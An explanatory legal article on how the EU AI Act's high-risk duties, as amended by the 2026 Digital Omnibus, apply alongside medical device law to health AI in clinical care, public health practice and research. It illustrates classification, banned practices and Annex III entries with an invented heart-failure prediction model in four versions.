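# High-risk duties for health AI under the EU AI Act and their reach into public health research

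## How the AI Act and medical device law fit together

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, takes effect in stages and covers nearly every sector, including health care. Its heaviest duties fall on the AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that help doctors diagnose or treat patients. Two earlier regulations already govern whether a company may sell such systems in the EU: Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices (the MDR) and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (the IVDR) on in vitro diagnostic devices, which are tests on samples such as blood. The maker of a medical AI system therefore often has to comply with both the AI Act and one of these regulations.

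In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. As of December 2026, a medical AI system must fully comply with medical device law, while the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply for another twelve to twenty months.

### Four classes of risk and two routes into the high-risk class

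The weight of the Act's rules depends on risk, meaning how likely a harm is combined with how severe it would be. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act distinguish four classes:

- Unacceptable risk: Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, among them certain kinds of social scoring.
- High risk: a company may sell the system, but only after meeting requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.
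- Transparency risk: people must learn that they are talking to a chatbot, for example, or that an image is a deepfake.
- Minimal or no risk: the Act adds almost nothing beyond a general duty to support the AI literacy of staff. An estimate from the time of the original proposal put 85% of AI systems here.

The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rules, sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The product route, Article 6(1), applies to AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law requires a third party to assess that product before sale. For medical devices, the third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated to do these assessments. The listed-use route, Article 6(2), applies to the uses that Annex III of the Act lists in eight sensitive areas, whether or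 not any product law covers the system. Some systems meet both tests, and their providers follow the assessment procedure in device law.

"High-risk" has different meanings in the AI Act and medical device law. According to Recital 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Recital AI Act 51*, the MDR and IVDR require third-party assessment for medium-risk products as well as high-risk ones. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before a law's articles; they guide interpretation but create no duties.) A device that is medium-risk under the MDR or IVDR can therefore be a high-risk AI system under the AI Act.

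### One model, four versions

*General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the European Commission's summary of its draft guidelines, sets out two questions to settle before considering either route: whether the software is an AI system, and what its intended purpose is. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, which not every automated tool does. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Because classification depends on purpose, two systems with identical code can fall under different rules.

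Take an invented model that estimates, from health records, a person's risk of hospital admission for heart failure. It exists in four versions:

- Version A shows the estimate to the doctor who is treating the patient.
- Version B gives the estimate to a regional health authority, which uses it to decide who gets a place in a home-monitoring programme.
- Version C runs only inside a university study.
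- Version D adds up the estimates into regional forecasts, which planners use to decide how many hospital beds to provide.

Version A belongs to clinical care, where a professional makes decisions about an individual patient. Versions B and D belong to public health practice, in which authorities protect and plan for the health of a whole population. Version C is public health research, which aims to produce knowledge rather than to make decisions about anyone in the data. The AI Act does not define any of these three fields, but its rules affect each one differently.

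Clinical tools usually come under the Act through device law and the product route. The Act has no separate category for public health practice. Version B decides who receives a service, so its provider has to check Annex III. Version D is a population-level use, one that describes or plans for groups without deciding about an identified person, and it may well fit neither the product route nor Annex III. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, according to the amended text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

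That exemption applies to the system, not to the people who use it. According to recital 25 of the original Act, as published by the Council of the EU, any other AI system remains subject to the Act even when researchers use it for research, and a system that comes out of exempt research must comply once someone places it on the market or puts it into service. If the university gives version C to a cardiology ward as a working tool, the system then counts as version A.

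Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina (2026), in *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*, argue on this basis that critics who say the Act obstructs innovation confuse research with market regulation. Their argument is right for laboratory work but less complete for health research. Much health research has to take place in clinics with real patients, and the exclusion in Article 2(8) for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

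### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

Most of the Act's duties fall on either providers or deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. According to *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Act's provider corresponds to the manufacturer under the MDR and IVDR.

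If a software firm sells version A to a hospital, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. But if the hospital's own data team builds version A for use on its wards, the hospital holds both roles and carries both sets of duties, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. Flores Ceballos and colleagues see this as a weak point, since the Act relies heavily on providers to assess themselves and hospitals often have little organisational or technical capacity for AI governance. This is less of a concern for a system that needs a notified body's assessment, though the hospital must still do much of the preparatory work.

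A public health institute can be a deployer or a provider. If it buys version B and uses it to allocate places, it is a deployer. If it pays a contractor to build version D and distributes it to regional planners under its own name, it is a provider, even if the software is free. As the provider of version D, it has few obligations under the Act unless that version is high-risk.

The Act covers providers outside the EU who sell into it, as well as providers and deployers abroad when people use the system's output in the EU. A company that ran version A on American servers and sent only the scores to a hospital in Lisbon would still be covered.

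### What device law covers and what the AI Act adds

The law firm Timelex explains in *Navigating Compliance Considerations Under the AI Act for AI-Driven Medical Devices* that the MDR has applied in full since 26 May 2021 and the IVDR since 26 May 2022, and that both cover software with a medical purpose. A manufacturer may affix the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, only if the device satisfies essential safety and performance requirements and has passed a conformity assessment, according to *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article in the Oslo Law Review. Device law mainly concerns whether a product is clinically safe and does what its manufacturer claims.

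The AI Act adds requirements aimed at problems particular to AI. Recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency.

A health AI model trained mainly on men's records might be biased, predicting hospital admissions well on average but underestimating the risk for women. A model can also be opaque. A doctor who sees "high risk" without any indication of why has little basis for accepting or rejecting the estimate. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Models can also drift, becoming less accurate as treatments, coding habits or the population change while the software stays the same. The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release.

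The Act differs most from traditional product safety law in how it addresses effects on fundamental rights. Version B could predict admissions accurately and injure nobody, yet still exclude poorer patients because they have fewer recorded contacts with doctors. The Act's definition of a serious incident therefore includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, alongside death and serious harm to health.

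The MDR and the AI Act apply together, and the risks they cover overlap. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, describes the MDR as the more specific law and the AI Act as the more general one. Lawyers often use those terms when the specific law displaces the general, but the MDR does not displace the AI Act. According to recital 64 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the independent website artificialintelligenceact.eu, the laws must operate together because sectoral product law "does not deal with risks specific to AI systems". This overstates the contrast, because device law already governs performance, and a device that misses heart failure in women performs badly as a device.

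Lawmakers have since conceded that the laws may overlap. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular AI Act duties can be reduced. Lawmakers went further for machinery and moved the AI requirements into machinery law, but medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and medical device law.

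In practice, a manufacturer can combine much of the paperwork for the two laws. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board jointly adopted the main guidance, MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers that the Commission announced on 19 June 2025 (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). According to a summary by the certification company NSF, the guidance says that high-risk medical AI must comply with both laws, and that manufacturers can build the AI Act's duties into their existing MDR or IVDR processes (NSF, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). The guidance predates the Digital Omnibus, so it is not a reliable source for dates.

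### When the high-risk rules start to apply

The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products, but many member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities, and the technical standards were late. Once the Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. Without these standards, each company has to work out for itself what terms such as adequate data quality mean.

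According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. In recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

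| Date | What starts to apply | Date before the amendment | Version of the model most likely affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses (Article 6(2) and Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | B |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for the product route (Article 6(1) and Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | A |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities | Unchanged | Older copies of A or B in public bodies |

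These dates come from the Official Journal, and some summaries differ from it. The European Commission's question-and-answer page gives the new starting dates correctly but still uses 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems. It also lists 31 December 2030 as the deadline for public authorities, but that date comes from a separate rule on the EU's large-scale IT systems.

### Systems already on the market

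Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a system already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules start only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless. The comparison of old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows that lawmakers replaced a fixed cut-off of 2 August 2026 with the date on which the high-risk chapter applies. That chapter now has two starting dates, so the natural reading is that the cut-off is 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

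Whether the new requirements apply depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reaches the market. Suppose a firm lawfully sells version A to a single hospital in July 2028. According to recital 39, it may keep selling units without additional certification as long as the design remains unchanged, so it could supply fifty more hospitals in 2029. This gives firms an incentive to release early and then leave the design alone, which is awkward for software that needs updating as patients and treatments change. The postponement also has a downside for patients, because every product that reaches the market during the extra months can stay outside the new requirements for as long as its design stays the same.

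The Act does not define "significant change", but Recital 177 of the original text, in an extract from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, equates it in substance with "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition fits older systems poorly because they never had an AI Act assessment to compare the change with.

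Recital 177 mentions changes in design or intended purpose, while Article 111(2) and the newer recital 39 mention only design. If a firm re-labelled an older version D as version B in 2029 without changing the code, the article's wording would favour the firm, but recital 177 would count against it. The safer course is to treat a new purpose as a new system, since the new purpose creates the risk to the people concerned.

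Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. Lawmakers did not change this deadline when they moved the others, so the period between the start of the listed-use rules and the deadline has shrunk from four years to two years and eight months. Article 3 does not define "public authority", so a publicly owned hospital may not be able to tell from the Act alone whether the deadline applies to it. A health authority that runs version B is clearly covered and should write the 2030 date into its contract with the supplier.

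## Deciding whether a health AI system is high-risk as a medical device

A health AI system is high-risk under the product route, Article 6(1), if the software is a medical device, the AI is either the device itself or a safety component inside it, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. A system that does not meet all three conditions may still be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III.

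The MDR and IVDR govern the questions about devices. The main guidance on these questions is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-11. The group, which is made up of member state representatives, revised it in June 2025. For the AI Act's own test, providers can consult the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret these laws authoritatively.

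There was no sign of a final version of the Commission's guidelines by early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, did not list final guidelines among the latest AI Act developments. The draft is therefore still the best indication of how authorities will read Article 6, but it predates the Digital Omnibus and quotes the old definition of a safety component.

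### Is the software a medical device?

Under Article 2 of the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to be used for a medical purpose, which includes the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis and treatment of disease. The directive that the MDR replaced did not list prediction or prognosis. A program that only estimates what will happen to a patient can now be a device, even if it makes no diagnosis or recommendation.

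OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the document, bases the decision almost entirely on what the manufacturer claims the software does, and hardly at all on how the software works. A spreadsheet does not become a device because a hospital uses it, and recital 19 of the MDR also excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. A step counter sold for fitness is therefore outside the MDR, but the MDR would cover the same counter if its maker sold it for detecting a relapse in heart failure patients.

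MDCG turns the definition into a series of checks. The software must do more with data than store, archive, transmit or search it, must do so for the benefit of individual patients, and must have one of the medical purposes in the definition. A program that reads a patient's heart tracing and flags an abnormal rhythm passes every check, while a database that retrieves an old tracing fails the first.

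The Court of Justice took a similar line in *Snitem*, a 2017 case about French prescribing software decided under the old directive. It held that a function which uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though the software never acts on the body. The Court limited its holding to that function. One product can therefore contain both modules that are devices and modules that are not, and the manufacturer must draw the boundary between them. An electronic record system with a billing module and a sepsis alarm is a common example.

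### The individual-patient test

For public health, the check about individual patients is the most important of these. MDCG's examples of software that fails it include software that only aggregates population data, generic treatment pathways that address no particular patient, medical atlases, and software intended only for epidemiological studies or registers. None of these is a medical device, so however sophisticated their AI is, none can be high-risk by the product route.

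The restriction fits device law, which requires a manufacturer to produce clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed for the patients it serves. A forecast of regional influenza cases has no such patient. But the MDR's definition does not mention "individual patients". It refers to use "for human beings" and counts prevention of disease as a medical purpose, which, read literally, might cover a model that helps an authority contain an epidemic. The exclusion of epidemiological tools therefore rests more on MDCG's guidance than on the regulation's text, and a court could in principle disagree with that guidance.

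Whether health software is a medical device depends on whether its output is for an individual patient, not on how many people are in the data or what kind of body runs it. An AI system that reads mammograms in a national screening programme may process a million women a year, but it is a device because each result decides whether a clinic calls one woman back. Software that a public health laboratory uses to read the genome of a tuberculosis sample and predict which drugs will work for the patient is also a device. If the laboratory puts the same genomes through a program that maps how the strain is spreading between cities, that program is epidemiological and is not a device.

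The word "only" in MDCG's examples also matters. A disease register that only counts cases is not a device. If its developer adds a feature that warns doctors when their patients' results worsen, that feature needs its own assessment because it does more than support the register.

The test does not depend on how much harm an error could cause. A bad forecast can leave a whole region short of intensive care beds, which might hurt more people than one faulty diagnostic tool. That harm is relevant to the debate over population-level uses, but it does not change the answer under device law.

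Software that passes these checks falls under either the MDR or the IVDR, depending mostly on its data. If the data come only from tests on samples such as blood or tissue, the IVDR applies. If the software combines laboratory results with other data, MDCG looks at which source substantially drives its intended purpose.

### Is the AI the device itself or a safety component?

According to the European Commission's draft, an AI system is itself the product if it reaches the market independently, has its own intended purpose and falls directly under one of the product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. The form of delivery does not matter, so a risk score that a record-system vendor adds through a software update or runs as a remote service can be high-risk, just like a program on a disc.

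Most diagnostic and predictive software is itself the product, so the term "safety component" does not apply to it. The amendment of July 2026 narrowed that term, but the change does not help a firm that sells a stand-alone program for reading chest X-rays. It matters for AI built into a larger product, such as a pump, ventilator, scanner or surgical robot. The European Commission's overview of the Act gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as its example of a safety component.

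The European Parliament and Council kept both parts of the old definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14). A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. They also defined "safety function", which now requires that the component's intended purpose be to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. According to Recital 7, the old wording was so unclear that it risked covering systems that posed no real danger, and being part of a regulated product does not by itself give a component a safety function.

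Three new paragraphs in Article 6 apply the definition:

- Article 6(1a) takes out AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) brings back any AI system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.
- Article 6(1c) concerns the need for third-party assessment. If a product needs that assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference, the need does not count.

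The examples in the Commission's draft come from lifts, vehicles, toys, farm equipment and household appliances, so the medical example here is an analogy. Suppose device law requires a notified body to assess an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. An AI component that detects a dangerous flow rate and stops the pump is high-risk because its purpose is to prevent harm, which gives it a safety function. An AI component that predicts when the ward will run out of tubing and drafts an order is not high-risk, because it has no safety function and a nurse can order the tubing by hand if it fails.

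Suppose the pump also contains AI that saves battery power. Its purpose is efficiency, which points to Article 6(1a). But if a fault in the AI could shut the pump down halfway through a dose of a heart drug, Article 6(1b) still makes it a safety component. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to a household gas appliance. AI that optimises combustion has no safety function, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire.

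The exemption in Article 6(1a) is therefore narrower in medicine than it first appears. Many functions that manufacturers would call performance optimisation can harm a patient if they fail. For example, an AI component that sharpens images from a fast scan might remove a small tumour from the picture. The Commission counts false negatives, false positives, delays, loss of availability and gradual decline in performance as failures. The danger must be more than theoretical. Serious harm to mental health counts, but purely financial loss or inconvenience does not.

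The provider needs different evidence for each half of the definition. The instructions, technical documentation and sales material, all of which the provider writes, show whether a component has a safety function. Assessing the danger from failure requires examining the system's architecture and analysing how it can fail. A manufacturer that relies on Article 6(1a) should keep that analysis on file, because calling the component a convenience feature proves little.

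### Does the device need a notified body?

The MDR has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. The manufacturer of an ordinary class I device declares compliance on its own responsibility. For class IIa and above, a notified body must take part. Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR is the decisive provision for software.

Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

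Diagnostic software almost always needs a notified body under this rule, because software meant to inform a diagnosis is at least class IIa, even when the illness is mild. The rule's wording for the higher classes is also broad, since almost any wrong medical decision "may" cause death in some patient. MDCG narrows it by considering both how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries in the decision, though no combination of the two leads to class I. For example, software that diagnoses a critical condition goes into class III, while software that only informs the care of a patient in the same condition can stay in class IIa.

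Class I covers the remaining software with a medical purpose, which neither informs diagnosis or treatment nor monitors a bodily process. One of MDCG's examples is an app that predicts fertile days for people trying to conceive. The app is a medical device and must comply with the MDR, but it doesn't need a notified body, so it is not high-risk by the product route even if it uses AI.

Which software belongs in class I is still disputed. NSF's *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1* (2025) lists new guidance on disease-prevention software among the changes in the 2025 revision. This addresses a gap in Rule 11, which mentions diagnosis and therapy but not prevention or prediction. The revision also added an example of class I software, which regulatory consultants welcomed as a clarification, though OpenRegulatory still called the situation a mess. Manufacturers already had a strong incentive to argue for class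 I, because it avoids the cost of a notified body. From August 2028, a successful argument will also avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties.

The IVDR has four classes, from A, the lowest, to D. Class A includes general laboratory products and instruments. A manufacturer can place a non-sterile class A product on the market without a notified body, but products in classes B, C and D all need one. A test that no specific rule covers goes into class B under the IVDR, whereas the MDR's Rule 11 puts software outside its specific categories into class I. AI that interprets patient samples will therefore nearly always need a notified body.

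| Class | Example | Notified body needed? | High-risk by the product route, if the AI is the device or a safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR class I | App that predicts fertile days to support conception | No | No |
| MDR class IIa | Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a patient's doctor | Yes | Yes |
| MDR class IIb | App that detects abnormal heartbeats to guide a doctor's diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
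| MDR class III | Image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | General laboratory instrument | No | No |
| IVDR classes B to D | Software that reads tissue slides to diagnose cancer (class C) | Yes | Yes |

Some class I devices need a notified body to assess only one aspect, such as the accuracy of a measuring function. Article 6(1) does not distinguish between partial and full assessments, so a cautious provider of measuring software would assume that a partial one meets the condition.

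The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the MDCG has confirmed that high-risk status under the AI Act does not raise a device's class under the MDR or IVDR. The device's class does affect whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, but only by determining whether it needs a notified body.

An AI component can be safety-critical without being high-risk, because the device itself must also need a notified body. A powered wheelchair, for example, is normally a class I device. If its maker adds AI that detects obstacles and brakes, the AI is clearly a safety component, but it is not high-risk because the wheelchair needs no notified body. The wheelchair's wireless remote control might have to undergo a third-party check under radio equipment law, purely because it could interfere with other transmitters. Article 6(1c) now makes clear that such a check does not make the AI high-risk either.

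This section is based on the MDR as it stands in December 2026, but a reform is under negotiation. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations with a commercial interest in third-party testing, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

### Devices that hospitals make for their own use

Hospitals and laboratories also build software for their own use. Article 5(5) of the MDR and its counterpart in the IVDR exempt these in-house devices from most of device law, including assessment by a notified body, but the general safety and performance requirements still apply. To qualify, the institution must not transfer the device to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale. It must also have a suitable quality management system, justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs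 at an appropriate level of performance, and publish a declaration about the device. Under the MDR, health institutions include organisations that promote public health, so the tuberculosis laboratory in the earlier example could use the IVDR's version of the rule.

MDCG 2025-6, the joint guidance on the AI Act and EU medical device law, makes high-risk status under Article 6(1) depend on whether a notified body is involved. Under that test, a genuine in-house device is not high-risk under Article 6(1), whatever class a commercial version would fall into.

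One argument against this result relies on a weak analogy. In its draft, the European Commission says that a manufacturer cannot escape high-risk status by choosing a lighter assessment procedure where product law offers a choice, because what matters is that lawmakers subjected the type of product to closer scrutiny. One could say the same of an in-house program that would be in class IIb if a company sold it. But the Commission is writing about toys and machinery, whose makers may check their own products instead of using a third party if they follow harmonised standards. Article 5(5) removes the assessment procedure altogether, and high-risk status under Article 6(1) depends on whether the product "is required" to undergo one.

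Patients face the same risk whether a hospital buys version A, the heart failure model for doctors, or has its own data team build an equivalent, but only the purchased system has been examined by a notified body and carries the high-risk duties. This outcome is uncomfortable, though the requirement to justify the lack of a commercial alternative limits the problem somewhat, since it should stop hospitals from copying products they could buy.

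In-house status is also easy to lose. If the hospital passes its model to another hospital that is a separate legal entity, the model needs assessment by a notified body and becomes high-risk. The same can happen when a company brings an equivalent device to market and the justification for the in-house model no longer holds. With or without in-house status, the hospital is a provider under the AI Act, so the bans in Article 5 and the high-risk uses listed in Annex III still apply to its system.

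### Classifying versions A and D

Version A shows a doctor the risk that a particular patient will soon need hospital admission for heart failure. It is a medical device because it predicts the course of a disease in an individual. The firm sells it as a standalone program, so the AI is itself the device and the question of whether it is a safety component does not arise. The doctor will use the estimate to decide on treatment, such as adjusting drugs or arranging an earlier appointment, so the program is in class IIa at least.

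A notified body might argue for class IIb because a falsely low score could delay treatment until the patient seriously deteriorates. The choice of class does not change the result under the AI Act, since both classes require assessment by a notified body. The result would also be the same if the model relied so heavily on blood results that the IVDR applied, because the IVDR's default class B requires a notified body too. Version A is therefore high-risk by the product route.

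Version D adds up the estimates to produce regional forecasts for planning beds. It does far more than store or search data, but its output concerns no individual patient, so it fits MDCG's example of software that only aggregates population data. It is therefore not a medical device and fails the first condition of the product route to high-risk status. Using personal estimates in the calculation does not change this, as long as the product neither shows them to users nor offers them for anyone's care. If planners could click on a region and open a list of names with scores, the firm would struggle to argue that the software only aggregates.

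Version B, which an authority uses to allocate places in a home-monitoring programme, is harder to classify. Each score concerns an identified person, and monitoring is a form of care. If the provider presents the tool as a way to find patients who would benefit medically, it is probably a medical device. If the provider presents it as a way to share out a fixed budget, there is a better case that its purpose is administrative, but the decision still affects patients, and the uses listed in Annex III may then apply.

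### How a sales claim changes the answer

Both the MDR and the AI Act count promotional material as evidence of intended purpose. Suppose the firm behind version D has advertised that it "forecasts heart failure admissions by region", then changes the line to say that it "finds the patients who need treatment today to stay out of hospital". The code is the same, but the software is now advertised as making predictions about individual patients to guide their treatment. It therefore passes the individual-patient test, falls in class IIa or higher and needs assessment by a notified body. The firm now has an uncertified medical device and, once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a high-risk AI system.

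The European Commission writes in its draft that excluding high-risk uses, for example in the terms of service, is insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the material. The firm therefore could not rely on a disclaimer alone. It would have to withdraw the claim from the brochure, the website and the sales presentation, and make sure the instructions match.

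A vague description of a system's purpose is also risky. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A firm that sold version D as "a heart failure risk engine for any health organisation" could therefore have it classed as high-risk. This reading is open to challenge, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and deals with reasonably foreseeable misuse separately. Until a court rules on the point, a narrow and explicit description is safer.

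Sometimes a customer changes the system's intended purpose. For example, a hospital group might buy version D for planning, then extract the personal estimates and use them to call patients in for treatment. If that change makes the system high-risk, the hospital group takes on the provider's duties under Article 25(1) of the AI Act. The amended Article 25(2) then requires the original firm to help by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The firm is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the maker of version D has reason to include that term in its contracts from the first sale.

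## Checking for banned and listed uses in health services and insurance

An AI system that is not a medical device can still be banned under Article 5 or high-risk under Annex III, because the AI Act regulates some uses directly, whatever the product. Providers and deployers should check Article 5 first, since meeting the high-risk requirements does not make a banned practice lawful. The bans also cover certified medical devices, and most have applied since 2 February 2025.

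### Banned practices and their medical exceptions

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban would cover a clinic's chatbot that invented alarming test results to sell unnecessary operations, but not a truthful message urging a patient to take their heart tablets.

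Article 5(1)(b) sets a similar test for AI that exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. An example would be an insurer's automated sales agent that picked out callers with dementia and talked them into cancelling cover they needed. Illness alone is not a listed vulnerability, although a long-term impairment can count as a disability.

According to recital 29 of the Act, neither ban affects medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental illness or physical rehabilitation, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, for instance on explicit consent. A psychologist may therefore prescribe an app that gradually exposes a consenting patient with a phobia to what they fear. A wellness company that uses the same techniques without clinical involvement cannot rely on this recital.

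The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) applies to both public bodies and companies and has no medical exception. It covers systems that evaluate people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to worse treatment that is either out of proportion to the behaviour or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban would probably apply if a health authority moved patients down the list for hip surgery because they had fallen behind on their rent. Version B, an authority's heart failure model, uses health records to allocate home monitoring. Because the data and the service both concern health, the ban should not apply unless the authority adds unrelated data, such as debts.

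Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Act, emotion recognition uses biometric data such as a face or voice. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that emotion recognition systems are still high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III if they fall within this exception or are used outside work and education.

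A hospital that analysed nurses' voices to detect irritability would break the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. Cameras that detect a surgeon falling asleep would not, because the Act counts fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. A clinic that inferred sadness from a patient's voice as part of treatment would be using a high-risk system. An employer that measured staff stress as a well-being benefit would have a weak claim to the medical exception, since it would not be treating anyone.

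The newest ban relevant to health comes from the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, the ban has applied to AI that creates or alters realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Recital 12 allows for medical uses such as anatomical simulations and mammograms if the patient consents. In exceptional cases where a patient cannot consent, such as an emergency, medical professionals may also use such images for diagnosis and treatment. The ban does not cover software that only improves the contrast of an existing image.

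### Public benefits and healthcare services

Annex III is exhaustive, so an unlisted use cannot make a system high-risk under Article 6(2), however serious its consequences. The European Commission says that adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, because it does not change the system's intended purpose. The full list is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, where the main health entries are points 5(a), 5(c) and 5(d).

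Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, "including healthcare services". It also covers AI they use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. Several of these terms need interpretation.

The AI Act does not define "public authorities", so the European Commission borrows a definition from *Fish Legal*, a Court of Justice case about environmental information. The definition covers bodies that form part of the state's administration, and public or private bodies that use special legal powers to provide services of public interest. A regional health authority clearly qualifies, and so would many public hospitals. A contractor acts "on behalf of" an authority if the authority has delegated the task to it. Point 5(a) does not cover a private clinic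 that allocates places in its own programme, even though its decisions may affect patients just as seriously.

"Eligibility" covers whether someone receives a service and how much of it they receive. The European Commission considers either evaluating eligibility or granting benefits sufficient, although the entry joins them with "as well as" and a provider might argue that a system must do both. The Commission also includes denying benefits, which appears in recital 58 but not in the entry.

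The term "healthcare services" is the least certain part of the entry. Recital 58 describes essential services as those people need to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living, and the European Commission gives long-term care as its example of healthcare. The entry could cover only care that people apply for, much as they apply for welfare benefits, or it could cover all public healthcare, including AI that ranks a public hospital's waiting list for surgery. The Commission's examples favour the broader reading, because they treat the timing of a service as part of access to it.

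Those examples also appear on a separate European Commission web page, *Essential Services*. One high-risk example is a system that decides how to distribute limited home-care hours among people who are already eligible. Another is a system that assesses whether an outside body should examine an application for healthcare in depth. It is high-risk even though a case handler decides whether to forward the application. A system that flags sickness benefit claims for possible fraud is also high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend payment.

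### Life and health insurance

Point 5(c) covers AI for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance. Here too, the European Commission considers either activity enough for the point to apply, because a risk assessment alone can lead an insurer to refuse cover. Risk assessment includes setting exclusions, deductibles and limits on what the policy pays.

The entry applies to all types of insurer, including those established under public law, and to private policies that supplement a universal public system. The European Commission extends it to private long-term care insurance, to life insurance that pays off a loan, and to personal pensions that could significantly affect someone's livelihood in old age. The entry also covers group pricing. For example, a system is high-risk if it predicts the yearly medical costs of a risk group and the insurer uses that prediction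 to set the members' premium.

The entry does not cover designing a new life insurance product if the system does not assess or price individual cases. Nor does it cover handling claims, although the European Commission concedes that the outcome may affect what people get from their insurance. The wording supports excluding claims handling, since checking whether a policy covers a bill is different from assessing a future risk. But for a patient, a refused claim for heart surgery can be worse than a higher premium. An insurer that acts as a public authority, or on behalf of one, should also check point 5(a), which covers the refusal of benefits.

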